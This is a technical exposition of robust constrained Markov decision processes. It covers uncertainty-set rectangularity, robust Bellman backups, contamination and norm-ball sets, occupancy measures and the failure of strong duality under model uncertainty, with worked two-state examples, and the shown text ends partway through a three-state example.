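# Robust constrained Markov decision processes and the failure of strong duality under model uncertainty

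## The problem of meeting constraints when the dynamics are uncertain

A robust constrained Markov decision process (RCMDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decision-making in which the decision-maker tries to maximise reward while keeping certain other quantities within limits, without knowing exactly how the environment responds to its actions. It combines two older models: the constrained Markov decision process, which has the limits but treats the environment's behaviour as known, and the robust Markov decision process, which allows for uncertainty about that behaviour but has no limits. Most work on RCMDPs belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves a rule of behaviour by trial and error, usually in a simulator, before engineers apply the rule to a real system.

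### A robot that stays within its limits only in simulation

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, trained controllers for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and rewarded it for following commands about its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. Excessive joint motion can make the legs collide, which may topple or damage the robot, so the researchers added a cost of 1 for each time step when any joint was past 75% of its angular limit in either direction, and 0 otherwise. The accumulated cost had to stay within a budget.

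All training took place in simulation. The baseline method was domain randomisation, a standard technique that randomises the simulator's physical parameters so that training covers many slightly different robots. Controllers trained this way kept to the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real robot, over ten trials each. The same happened with a remote-controlled race car, and with the robot when the researchers used a different learning algorithm.

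One problem is that no simulator is exact. Another is that domain randomisation constrains the average cost over the random parameter settings, so a low cost in some settings can offset a high cost in others, but the real robot is a single system whose parameters may be among the high-cost ones. More randomness does not necessarily help. In a simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the resulting controllers still broke the constraint in a test environment with more realistic tyres and motor. An RCMDP replaces the average with a worst case.

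### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite in most of the theory. At each step the decision-maker observes the current state s, takes an action a and collects a reward r(s, a). The system then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities make up the transition model P, also called the dynamics. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

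A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In full generality it may depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it amounts to one probability distribution over actions per state. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards:

R(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight and keeps their sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The value of a stationary policy solves a set of linear equations, one per state, in which the value of a state equals the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Grand-Clément (2026) proves the classical result that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, in the lecture notes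 *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Such an optimal policy may not exist once constraints or uncertainty are added.

### Adding a constraint

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a second quantity besides the reward, the utility c(s, a). Write U(π, P) for its expected discounted sum, computed in the same way as R(π, P). The problem is

maximise R(π, P) over policies π, subject to U(π, P) ≥ b,

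where the number b is the threshold. A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. With several constraints there are several utilities, each with its own threshold.

Many papers work with costs and upper limits instead, as in the robot's budget. If the discounted cost C(π, P) must be at most d, we can convert to the utility form by taking the utility to be minus the cost and the threshold to be −d. To keep utilities between 0 and 1, we can instead use one minus the cost, and the threshold becomes 1/(1 − γ) − d. With γ = 0.99 and a cost budget of 10, the discounted utility must reach 90. Under uncertainty, the worst case is the model with the highest cost, which is also the model with the lowest utility.

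### An example with two states

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an MDP small enough to solve by hand. The process starts in state s0, which gives a reward of 1 per step and no utility. State s1 gives a utility of 1 and no reward, and always leads back to s0. In s0, action a0 keeps the process there, while action a1 moves it to s1 with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves it in s0. The discount factor is 0.5.

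The only choice that matters is the probability x of taking a1 in s0. Together with p it gives the chance of moving from s0 to s1 in one step, q = x(1 − p). Let R be the reward value from s0. From s1 the reward value is 0.5R, because the system collects nothing there and returns to s0 one step later. So

R = 1 + 0.5[(1 − q)R + q · 0.5R], which gives R = 2/(1 + 0.5q).

The utility value U from s0 follows in the same way. From s1 it is 1 + 0.5U, hence

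U = 0.5[(1 − q)U + q(1 + 0.5U)], which gives U = q/(1 + 0.5q).

Each step yields exactly one unit of either reward or utility, and the discounted sum of one unit per step is 2. The two values therefore always add up to 2, so any increase in the utility value lowers the reward value by the same amount.

In their numerical illustration, Ma and colleagues set the threshold at 1. No policy can reach it, because always taking a1 yields a utility of only 6/11, or about 0.55, when p = 0.25, the lowest value they allow. A threshold of 0.1 avoids this problem. All numbers for the example with that threshold are new calculations and do not come from the paper.

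If p is known to be 0.5, the constraint q/(1 + 0.5q) ≥ 0.1 requires q ≥ 2/19. Visits to s1 reduce the reward, so the best policy sets q = 2/19. It takes a1 with probability x = 4/19, about 0.21, and has a reward value of 1.9.

### The Lagrangian and its dual

A common way to solve a constrained problem is to move the constraint into the objective at a price. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π, P) + λ[U(π, P) − b],

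where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of a unit of utility. Consider a fixed policy and the value of λ that makes L smallest. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or positive, λ = 0 is the smallest choice, and L equals the reward value. If the policy falls short, the bracket is negative and a growing λ drives L down without limit. Maximising over policies after minimising over λ therefore reproduces the constrained problem exactly. This is the primal problem.

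The dual problem reverses the order. It first maximizes L over all policies for each λ, which gives the dual function, and then minimizes that function over λ. For any λ, the best feasible policy has a Lagrangian at least as large as its reward value, because the added term cannot be negative. The dual function therefore never falls below the primal optimum, and neither does its minimum, the dual optimum. This result is called weak duality, and it needs no assumptions about the MDP. The duality gap is the dual optimum minus the primal optimum (Ma and colleagues use the opposite sign), and strong duality means that this gap is zero.

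In the two-state example with p = 0.5, substituting R = 2 − U turns the Lagrangian into 2 − 0.1λ + (λ − 1)U, where U ranges from 0 to 0.4. For λ below 1, U = 0 maximizes the Lagrangian, and the dual function is 2 − 0.1λ. For λ above 1, U = 0.4 maximizes it, and the dual function is 1.6 + 0.3λ. The dual function reaches its minimum of 1.9 at λ = 1. This equals the primal optimum, so the duality gap is zero. However, the optimal multiplier does not identify an optimal policy, because at λ = 1 the Lagrangian is 1.9 for every policy, including the one that violates the constraint by never visiting s1.

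The gap is zero here because strong duality holds for a CMDP with one known model, as Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). They also proved that it holds approximately when policies are restricted to a sufficiently rich parametrised family, such as a large neural network. The result is surprising at first sight because strong duality in a maximisation problem usually follows from concavity, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the reward and utility values are not concave functions of the policy.

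Strong duality is also useful for computation. With one model and a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is, up to a constant, the value of an ordinary MDP with reward r + λc. Any standard reinforcement learning method can be applied to this MDP, leaving only the search for the multiplier. Primal-dual algorithms do both at once. They improve the policy for the current λ, raise λ when the policy violates the constraint, and lower it when the policy satisfies the constraint with slack.

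Theorems of this kind usually assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint with a margin ζ > 0. This margin bounds the optimal multiplier λ. At the optimal λ, the dual optimum is at least the Lagrangian of this policy, which is at least the policy's reward value plus λζ. So λ is at most the difference between the dual optimum and that reward value, divided by ζ. In the example, x = 1 gives a utility of 0.4, a margin of 0.3 and a reward value of 1.6. The bound is (1.9 − 1.6)/0.3 = 1, which equals the optimal multiplier. Without any margin, the multiplier might have to grow without bound.

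### From one model to a set of models

All of this presumes that P is known. In practice it comes from a simulator or from a finite record of observed transitions, and Grand-Clément stresses that a policy's value can depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so good performance under the estimate is no assurance of good performance under a slightly different model. A robust Markov decision process (RMDP) therefore replaces the single model with an uncertainty set 𝒫, for example all models whose probabilities lie within a small distance of the estimate, with a smaller distance where there are more observations. The estimate or simulator at the centre is the nominal model. The problem becomes

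maximise over π the minimum of R(π, P) over P in 𝒫.

A policy's robust value is its minimum value over the set of possible models. A common picture is a game in which the decision-maker commits to a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy then picks the worst model in the set. Most of the theory assumes rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose separately for each state or each state-action pair.

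An RCMDP applies the same treatment to reward and utility:

maximise over π the minimum of R(π, P) over P in 𝒫, subject to the minimum of U(π, P) over P in 𝒫 being at least b.

A feasible policy keeps its utility at or above the threshold under every model in the set, and an optimal policy earns at least the optimal value in reward under every model. The minimum over models is taken separately for reward and utility, so the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for utility.

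In the robust version of the two-state example, p can take any value between 0.25 and 0.75, with p = 0.5 as the nominal model. The policy that was optimal for p = 0.5, with x = 4/19, performs as follows.

| True value of p | Chance q of moving to s1 | Reward value | Utility value (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.158 | 1.854 | 0.146 |
| 0.50 | 0.105 | 1.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.75 | 0.053 | 1.949 | 0.051 |

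At p = 0.75 the policy delivers about half the required utility but more reward than planned, so an engineer who watched only the reward would think the deployment had succeeded. Constraining only the mean utility doesn't prevent this shortfall: if a designer treats p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 as equally likely, x = 0.22 meets the constraint with an average utility of 0.103 but yields only 0.054 when p is 0.75.

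### Where the combined problem came from

Constrained MDPs and robust MDPs each had a mature theory before anyone combined them under the name "robust constrained MDPs". Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) proposed the combination that October in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*. A main motive was to transfer policies from simulation to reality. Their formulation minimises one worst-case cost while keeping a second worst-case cost within a budget, and they tried a Lagrangian algorithm on an inventory problem. The same month, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) presented the same problem in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They came to it from control engineering, where worn parts and uncalibrated sensors change a machine's dynamics after training. They also studied a milder version in which only the constraint has to hold in the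 worst case and the reward is an ordinary expected value.

Both papers used the Lagrangian from the CMDP. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in the reward-and-utility form above and aimed to provide the convergence theory that the earlier algorithms lacked. They had expected the duality gap to be zero, as it is for a CMDP, but found that the standard proof fails when the model is uncertain. Ma and colleagues later used the two-state example to show that the gap can be positive.

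## Uncertainty sets and the computation of worst-case values

Checking whether a policy is feasible in an RCMDP, or training a feasible one, requires computing robust values. In the two-state example this is easy, because only one number, p, is uncertain and the utility falls as p rises. A realistic model has a separate probability distribution for every state-action pair, and the uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many combinations of them. Whether an algorithm can find the worst combination efficiently depends mainly on which distributions the adversary may choose independently of one another.

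### Which choices are independent

An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if

𝒫 = product over all pairs (s, a) of 𝒫(s, a),

where 𝒫(s, a) is a set of allowed next-state distributions for action a in state s. Any combination of allowed distributions is then an allowed model, and the adversary can pick the worst distribution for one action without limiting its options for another. The two-state example has this form, since p affects only action a1 in s0 and everything else is known.

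An s-rectangular set is a product over states only:

𝒫 = product over all states s of 𝒫(s).

An element of 𝒫(s) fixes the next-state distributions of all the actions in s together, so the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within a state may be linked. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action has these probabilities swapped. A policy that takes each action half the time reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. If the adversary could choose separately for each action, it would make both lead to the bad state. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore have to randomise even without constraints, whereas an unconstrained problem with an (s,a)-rectangular set always has a deterministic optimal policy.

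Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, studied sets that link different states through shared factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + φᵣ(s, a) wᵣ(s′).

The weights φ are known, non-negative and add up to 1 for each state-action pair. Each factor wᵢ is a distribution over next states, and in an r-rectangular set the adversary picks each factor independently from its own set. For example, with two states, one action and one factor, both states have the same next-state distribution. That set is not s-rectangular, because an s-rectangular set would let the two distributions differ. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also r-rectangular, with one factor per pair. However, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that neither s- nor r-rectangularity includes the other.

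### The robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy

The linear equations for the value v of a stationary policy π under one known model P are called the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

The robust Bellman equation puts a minimum over P in 𝒫 in front of the right-hand side, separately in each state. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, each action has its own minimum and the equation becomes

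v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ min Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ],

with the minimum over distributions in 𝒫(s, a). For the robust utility, c replaces r. Computing the right-hand side for all states from a current guess of v is known as a backup.

The proof that the solution of this equation is the robust value starts from the fact that a backup is a contraction, meaning that if two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their backups differ by at most γd. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, v*, and repeated backups approach it from any starting guess. Each backup multiplies the largest error in any state by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99, about 230 backups guarantee a tenfold reduction.

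For any model P in the set, v* is at most the ordinary backup of v* under P, because the robust backup takes a minimum. Repeating the ordinary backup never lowers the values, and they converge to the policy's value under P. So v* is a lower bound on the policy's value under every model in the set, whether or not the set is rectangular.

If the set is s-rectangular, a model that attains the bound can be built by choosing, in each state, the distributions that achieve the minimum at v*. Together these choices form a single model P* in 𝒫. Under P*, v* solves the ordinary Bellman equation, so it is the policy's value under that model. The same P* is the worst case for every starting state. Without rectangularity, the set may contain no single model that combines these choices, and v* may then be strictly below the robust value.

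Grand-Clément describes the same computation as an MDP in which the adversary chooses the actions. The states are unchanged, an action in state s is an element of 𝒫(s), and the reward is the negative of the decision-maker's reward. Evaluating a policy in the worst case therefore means solving an ordinary MDP with many actions, where each backup minimises a linear function over 𝒫(s).

### The price of independence

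When the adversary's choices in different states are linked, the robust Bellman equation can underestimate the worst-case value, as a small constructed example shows. A process starts in state A or state C with equal probability. From A it moves to a good state with probability p, and from C with probability 1 − p; otherwise it moves to a bad state. The good state yields a utility of 1 per step for ever, the bad state yields nothing, and the discount factor is 0.5. The utility value is p from A and 1 − p from C, which averages 0.5 for every p between 0 and 1. The robust Bellman equation takes the worst p separately for each state, using p = 0 in A and p = 1 in C, and gives 0 for both. With a threshold of 0.4, a feasibility test based on the equation would reject a policy that is feasible under every model in the set.

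Rectangular sets can be pessimistic because they can include models already known to be wrong. Suppose a floor has the same friction everywhere, and an engineer knows only the range in which it lies. The smallest rectangular set that contains the possible models also contains models with high friction in some states and low friction in others. In an RCMDP, these extra models can lower the guaranteed reward and shrink the set of policies that satisfy the constraint, possibly leaving none.

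Without rectangularity, policy evaluation is intractable in general. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy over a general uncertainty set is NP-hard, and Kitamura and colleagues note that even approximating this value is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Goh and co-authors, that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem of deciding whether a network of one-way links has a round trip that visits each of its n nodes exactly once. Let the nodes be states with one action each, so that there is no policy to choose. The process starts at s0, and the reward is 1 on each visit to s0 and 0 elsewhere. The adversary spreads the transition probabilities over the existing links, subject to the condition that the probabilities into each state also add up to 1. Under this condition the average time between visits to s0 is at most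 n steps. Because γᵗ is convex in t, the value is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), with equality only if every return takes exactly n steps. The adversary can achieve this only if such a round trip exists, so anyone who could compute the worst-case value could also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The uncertainty set is convex and has a short description, but the worst-case value is hard to compute because the condition on incoming probabilities ties the states together.

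Some sets without rectangularity are still easy to evaluate. For a short list of models, we can compute the policy's value under each one and take the lowest, although finding a good policy for such a list can be NP-hard. Dynamic programming, which solves the problem through a fixed-point equation like the one above, places stricter requirements on the set. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that only s- and (s,a)-rectangular sets permit it in full generality. The proof depends on whether a single model in the set can attain the minimum for every state at once. The requirement applies to the convex hull of the set, because adding an average of its members to a rectangular set may leave a set that is no longer a product but does not change the worst cases.

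"Full generality" includes rewards that depend on the next state. When rewards depend only on the current state and action, as in the definition of an RCMDP used so far, r-rectangular sets also permit dynamic programming. The worst choice of a factor wᵢ is then the one that minimises the expected next value, and it is the same for every state that uses wᵢ. The adversary would therefore gain nothing from choosing the factor separately in each state. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that a policy's worst-case value over an r-rectangular set equals its worst-case value over a rectangular extension of that set. Goyal and Grand-Clement had proposed r-rectangular sets to reduce pessimism, and in their experiments the resulting policies did better than policies for an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal model. Given the later theorem, they presumably did better because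 the s-rectangular set was larger, not because the r-rectangular set linked the states.

### Contamination: a small chance of the worst next state

For some rectangular sets the minimum in the backup has a simple formula. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worked with the contamination set, which with P° as the nominal model and δ between 0 and 1 is

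𝒫(s, a) = { (1 − δ) P°(· | s, a) + δν : ν any distribution over states }.

With probability δ, the adversary decides where the system goes next. Its best choice is always the state with the lowest value, so

min Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = (1 − δ) Σₛ′ P°(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + δ min v.

(Wang and Zou minimise costs, so in their version the last term is the largest next cost.)

The two-state example illustrates the backup numerically, again with new calculations. The policy that was optimal for p = 0.5 chooses a1 with probability 4/19, and its nominal utility values, from which the backup starts, are 0.1 in s0 and 1.05 in s1. After a1, the nominal expected next utility is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 1.05 = 0.575. In the worst case with δ = 0.1, it drops to 0.9 · 0.575 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.5275. After a0 it stays at 0.1, because s0 is already the worst state for utility. The new value of s0 is 0.5 · (15/19 · 0.1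 + 4/19 · 0.5275) = 0.095. Further backups converge to 0.090, so a policy that exactly meets the threshold of 0.1 under the nominal model falls about 10% short in the worst case. To be feasible, it would have to choose a1 with probability 0.234 instead of 0.21.

For reward the worst state is s1, so the adversary pushes the system the other way, and the robust reward value from s0 falls from 1.9 to 1.814. In that worst case even a0, which never leaves s0 under the nominal model, leads to s1 with probability 0.1. Contamination allows jumps that the nominal model rules out, and this can make it very pessimistic. The term γδ min v is the same for every state and action, and substituting it into the Bellman equation gives

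v(s) = u(s) + [γδ/(1 − γ)] min u,

where u is the ordinary value under the nominal model with the smaller discount factor γ(1 − δ). For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bracket equals 0.99. A one per cent chance of contamination per step therefore gives the worst state in the whole system almost as much weight as the state in which the process starts.

*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) treats the extra term as a regulariser, a correction added to an ordinary backup, and notes a close resemblance to its results for 1-norm sets.

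### Norm balls: subtracting a correction term

A p-norm ball contains all distributions within a given distance of the nominal one:

𝒫(s, a) = { P°(· | s, a) + e : the entries of e add up to 0, ‖e‖ ≤ β }.

The radius β may differ between state-action pairs. The adversary wants to make Σ e(s′) v(s′) as negative as possible. Since the entries of e add up to 0, subtracting a constant ω from every v(s′) does not change this sum. Hölder's inequality then bounds the sum below by −β‖v − ω‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual norm, and the best choice of ω gives a bound that the adversary can reach. Hence

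min Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σₛ′ P°(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − βκ(v), with κ(v) = min over ω of ‖v − ω‖*.

The correction κ measures how much the values differ between states. For the 1-norm, it is half the gap between the largest and smallest values, and for the 2-norm, it is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean. If all next states have the same value, the adversary cannot lower the expected value, so the correction is zero.

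In the two-state example, the range of p from 0.25 to 0.75 is a 1-norm ball of radius 0.5 around the nominal distribution for a1, and the radius is 0 everywhere else. The radius is 0.5 because moving p from 0.5 to 0.75 shifts a probability of 0.25 from s1 to s0, which changes each of the two probabilities by 0.25. The correction for a1 is 0.5 · (1.05 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2375, which lowers the expected next utility from 0.575 to 0.3375. Using p = 0.75 directly gives the same result, 0.75 · 0.1 + 0.25 · 1.05 = 0.3375.

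| Uncertainty set | Expected next utility after a1 | Utility at s0 after one backup | Utility at s0 after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0.575 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Contamination, δ = 0.1 | 0.528 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| 1-norm ball, radius 0.5 for a1 only | 0.338 | 0.075 | 0.051 |

The formula is exact only when the adversary's choice has no negative probabilities. If a0 had the same radius of 0.5, the formula would return 0.1 − 0.2375 = −0.1375, which is lower than any utility in the system, whereas the true minimum is 0.1. The formula never overestimates the worst-case value, because allowing negative probabilities only enlarges the set, but it can greatly underestimate it when the nominal model contains near-certain transitions.

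When the actions in a state share one budget β, the set is s-rectangular and, by the same argument, the correction is multiplied by the dual norm of the policy's action probabilities. With the 2-norm, randomising reduces the damage the adversary can do, because this factor is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and about 0.71 if it chooses between two actions with equal probability.

### Models that change over time

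So far, the adversary has picked one model that applies at every time step. Wang and colleagues instead define the robust value using a sequence of models, one for each time step, all from the same set. This gives the adversary more choices, so the minimum is lower or equal.

For a stationary policy and a rectangular set, the minimum over fixed models equals the minimum over models that change with time. The adversary who chooses the models faces an ordinary MDP, in which a changing model is a non-stationary policy. Such an MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary, so the worst sequence of models can repeat a single one. Grand-Clément and colleagues announce a more general equivalence for sets that permit dynamic programming, when rewards do not depend on the next state.

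The equality can fail when states share a parameter p. If a process passes through A and later through C, a fixed p that is harmful in A helps in C, but an adversary who can change p does harm in both. The equality can also fail when the policy has memory. In Grand-Clément's example with two swapped actions, let p be either 0 or 1. A policy with memory can try one action, see whether it reached the good state, and then stay with whichever action works. This succeeds against a fixed model, but an adversary who can change the model would reverse p after the first trial.

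In applications, the unknown parts of a model may be fixed or change over time. The unknown weight of a robot's load may stay constant for a whole run, while a joint wears as it moves. A worst-case guarantee for a stationary policy over a rectangular set covers both cases, provided that the changing model stays inside the set.

### Evaluation when only the nominal model can be sampled

A simulator often generates transitions without giving access to their probabilities. Under a single model, we can estimate a policy's value by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. In the robust problem, this average estimates the value under the nominal model, but we have no samples from the worst-case model.

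The contamination set gets round this difficulty because its backup splits into a part that needs samples and a part that doesn't. Wang and Zou used this in a robust version of temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method that corrects a value estimate after every step. Let Q(s, a) be the current estimate of the robust value of taking a in s and following π afterwards, and let V(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) Q(x, a). After observing a reward r, a next state s′ and a next action a′, the algorithm updates

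Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ(1 − δ) Q(s′, a′) + γδ min V − Q(s, a) ],

where α is a small step size. The simulator supplies s′, and the minimum comes from the table of current estimates. Averaged over next states and actions, the target equals the robust backup exactly. In the two-state example with δ = 0.1 and the earlier starting values, the utility target after a1 averages 0.4775 when the system lands in s1 and 0.05 when it stays in s0. The mean is 0.26375, which is the discount factor times the 0.5275 in the backup.

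An RCMDP needs such an estimate for the reward and another for each utility. The estimates can share a stream of transitions, but each needs its own minimum over all states. Wang and Zou prove convergence when Q is a table. Convergence with neural networks may require further conditions. When the state space is large or continuous, finding the minimum becomes a separate optimisation problem.

The minimum causes another problem once we want to improve the policy as well as evaluate it. Where two states tie for the lowest value, a small change in the policy can switch the adversary from one to the other, and the robust value may have a kink with no gradient. Wang and Zou smooth it with the log-sum-exp function, which for a minimum takes the form

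m(v) = −(1/σ) log Σₛ exp(−σ v(s)).

With S states, m(v) lies between min v − (log S)/σ and min v. A larger σ makes the approximation more accurate but increases the function's curvature, so gradient methods must take smaller steps. For the utility values 0.1 and 1.05, σ = 1 gives −0.227, while σ = 10 gives 0.09999. On a randomly generated problem with 12 states and 6 actions, Wang and Zou found that σ = 1 led to poor policies and that larger values gave results close to those of the unsmoothed method.

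In reward-and-utility form, the smoothed value is never above the true robust value, and it falls short by at most γδ(log S)/(σ(1 − γ)). Therefore, apart from sampling error, a policy whose smoothed utility reaches the threshold is also feasible for the original contamination set. The backup remains a contraction with log-sum-exp because changing every value by at most d changes m(v) by at most d. It would lose this property with a softmax average, which weights states by the exponentials of their values.

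Wang and Zou state, using the methods of their 2021 analysis, that smoothed robust TD needs on the order of ε⁻² samples to reach an error of ε. A tenfold smaller error thus takes about a hundred times as many samples, the same rate as for estimating an ordinary average. Learning a policy takes many more samples in their analysis. Their actor-critic algorithm, which alternates evaluation with gradient steps on the policy, needs on the order of ε⁻³ steps, each with an evaluation error of order ε². This requires on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples per step and ε⁻⁷ overall, even for a problem without constraints.

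## Why strong duality holds for a known model and fails for an uncertain one

A CMDP has zero duality gap even though its values are not concave functions of the policy, because it becomes a linear problem when we describe a policy by how often it leads to each state-action pair instead of by its action probabilities. This argument no longer works under model uncertainty, because the frequencies then depend on the adversary's choice of model as well as on the policy, and the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for utility.

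### Policies as visit frequencies

The occupancy measure of a policy π under a model P is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, so d(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the process spends taking action a in state s. The values follow directly:

R(π, P) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ) and U(π, P) = Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Both are linear in d. The remaining question is which distributions over state-action pairs are occupancy measures of some policy. Every visit to a state is either the start of the process or the result of an earlier transition, so an occupancy measure must satisfy, for every state s,

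Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. These are the flow equations. Conversely, any non-negative d that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ_b d(s, b),

with arbitrary action probabilities in states that d never visits. The reason is that, once this policy is fixed, the flow equations determine the state frequencies uniquely, so they must be the ones in d.

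When P is known, the flow equations are linear in d, so the set of achievable occupancy measures is convex. Any weighted average of two measures in the set is itself the occupancy measure of a single stationary policy.

That policy is usually not the average of the two policies. In the two-state example with p = 0.5, never taking a1 gives a utility value of 0, and always taking it gives 0.4. Averaging the two occupancy measures puts 0.5 on a0 in s0, 0.4 on a1 in s0 and 0.1 on s1. The matching policy takes a1 with probability 0.4/0.9 = 4/9, and its utility value is 0.2, halfway between 0 and 0.4. The average of the two policies takes a1 with probability 1/2, which gives 0.222.

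Policies with memory also satisfy the flow equations, so in a CMDP a stationary policy can achieve any combination of values that a policy with memory can. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that some stationary policy is optimal even with countably many states and actions, and computes such policies with a linear program.

### How convexity closes the gap

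In the new variables, a CMDP is a linear program that maximises Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)/(1 − γ) over non-negative d, subject to the flow equations and Σ d(s, a) c(s, a)/(1 − γ) ≥ b. In the two-state example with p = 0.5, the flow equations make the share of time in s1 a quarter of the share spent taking a1 in s0. The constraint requires a share of 0.05 in s1, so a1 takes 0.2 and a0 takes the remaining 0.75. The probability of taking a1 in s0 is then 0.2/0.95 = 4/19, as before.

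If a finite linear program has an optimal solution, its dual has the same optimal value. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, extended this linear-programming account to countable state spaces and total expected costs, which include discounted costs as a special case, and showed that there is no duality gap under suitable conditions.

A second route goes through the Lagrangian. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, summarise it in two steps. (An erratum has since withdrawn their main convergence result, but it does not affect this argument.) First, the reward and the priced constraint combine into a single reward, so that

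L(π, λ) = Σ d(s, a) [ r(s, a) + λ( c(s, a) − (1 − γ)b ) ] / (1 − γ).

The Lagrangian is linear in d for fixed λ and linear in λ for fixed d, and d ranges over a closed, bounded and convex set. Sion's minimax theorem therefore applies, so maximising over d and minimising over λ gives the same value in either order. The two orders are the primal and dual problems, so the duality gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves strong duality in a third way, which also covers continuous states and actions and shows most clearly how duality can fail. Let F(t) be the highest reward value among policies whose utility value is at least t. The paper calls F the perturbation function because it describes how the optimum changes with the threshold. To show that F is concave, take the best policies for two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, and average their occupancy measures. The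 policy with this averaged occupancy measure has a utility value of at least (t₁ + t₂)/2 and a reward value equal to the average of F(t₁) and F(t₂). So F at the midpoint of t₁ and t₂ is at least that average, and the same argument works for any other weights.

The dual function at λ equals the largest value of F(t) + λ(t − b) over all t. On a graph of F against t, this is the height at t = b of the straight line with slope −λ that rests on top of the curve. The dual optimum is the lowest such height over all λ, and the primal optimum is F(b), the curve's own height there. If F is concave, one of these lines touches the curve at t = b, so the two optima are equal. Slater's condition puts b strictly below the highest attainable utility, which rules out the case where only a vertical line would touch there.

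When p is known to be 0.5, the curve is the straight line F(t) = 2 − t for t between 0 and 0.4. A supporting line of slope −1 touches the curve at every point, which is why the optimal multiplier was 1 and every policy maximised the Lagrangian at that multiplier.

The picture of lines resting on a curve also holds for robust values, because it does not depend on how the values arise. An RCMDP therefore has a duality gap exactly when its trade-off curve at the threshold lies below every line that rests on the curve.

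### Two steps that fail under uncertainty

The proof combined reward and utility into one reward, which requires both values to come from the same model. The robust values can come from different models. In the robust two-state example, the Lagrangian adds a reward value at p = 0.25, where a1 is most effective, to a utility value at p = 0.75, where a1 is least effective.

For the policy that always takes a1, the robust reward value is 16/11 and the robust utility value is 2/9, which add up to 1.68. No single model yields this sum, because reward and utility add up to 2 under any one value of p. In general, the sum of two separate minima is at most the minimum of the sum. A designer who gave the combined reward r + λc to an ordinary robust MDP solver would therefore be solving a different and more optimistic problem. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason the Lagrangian of an RCMDP has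 a more complicated geometry.

They also found a difficulty that arises with only one quantity. Each policy has an occupancy measure under its worst model for reward, and the proof would need the set of these measures to be convex. Wang and colleagues show with a three-state example that the set may not be convex, because the worst model can change abruptly from one policy to another.

The process in the example starts in state 1, where action a gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2, while action b gives a reward of 2 and leads to state 3. States 2 and 3 each give a reward of 1 and lead back to state 1. The uncertainty set is the contamination set, so the worst model depends on which state has the lowest value. If the policy always takes a, state 1 has the lowest value. If it always takes b, states 2 and 3 tie for the lowest. If it randomises, state 1 has the lowest value whenever the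 probability of a exceeds one half.

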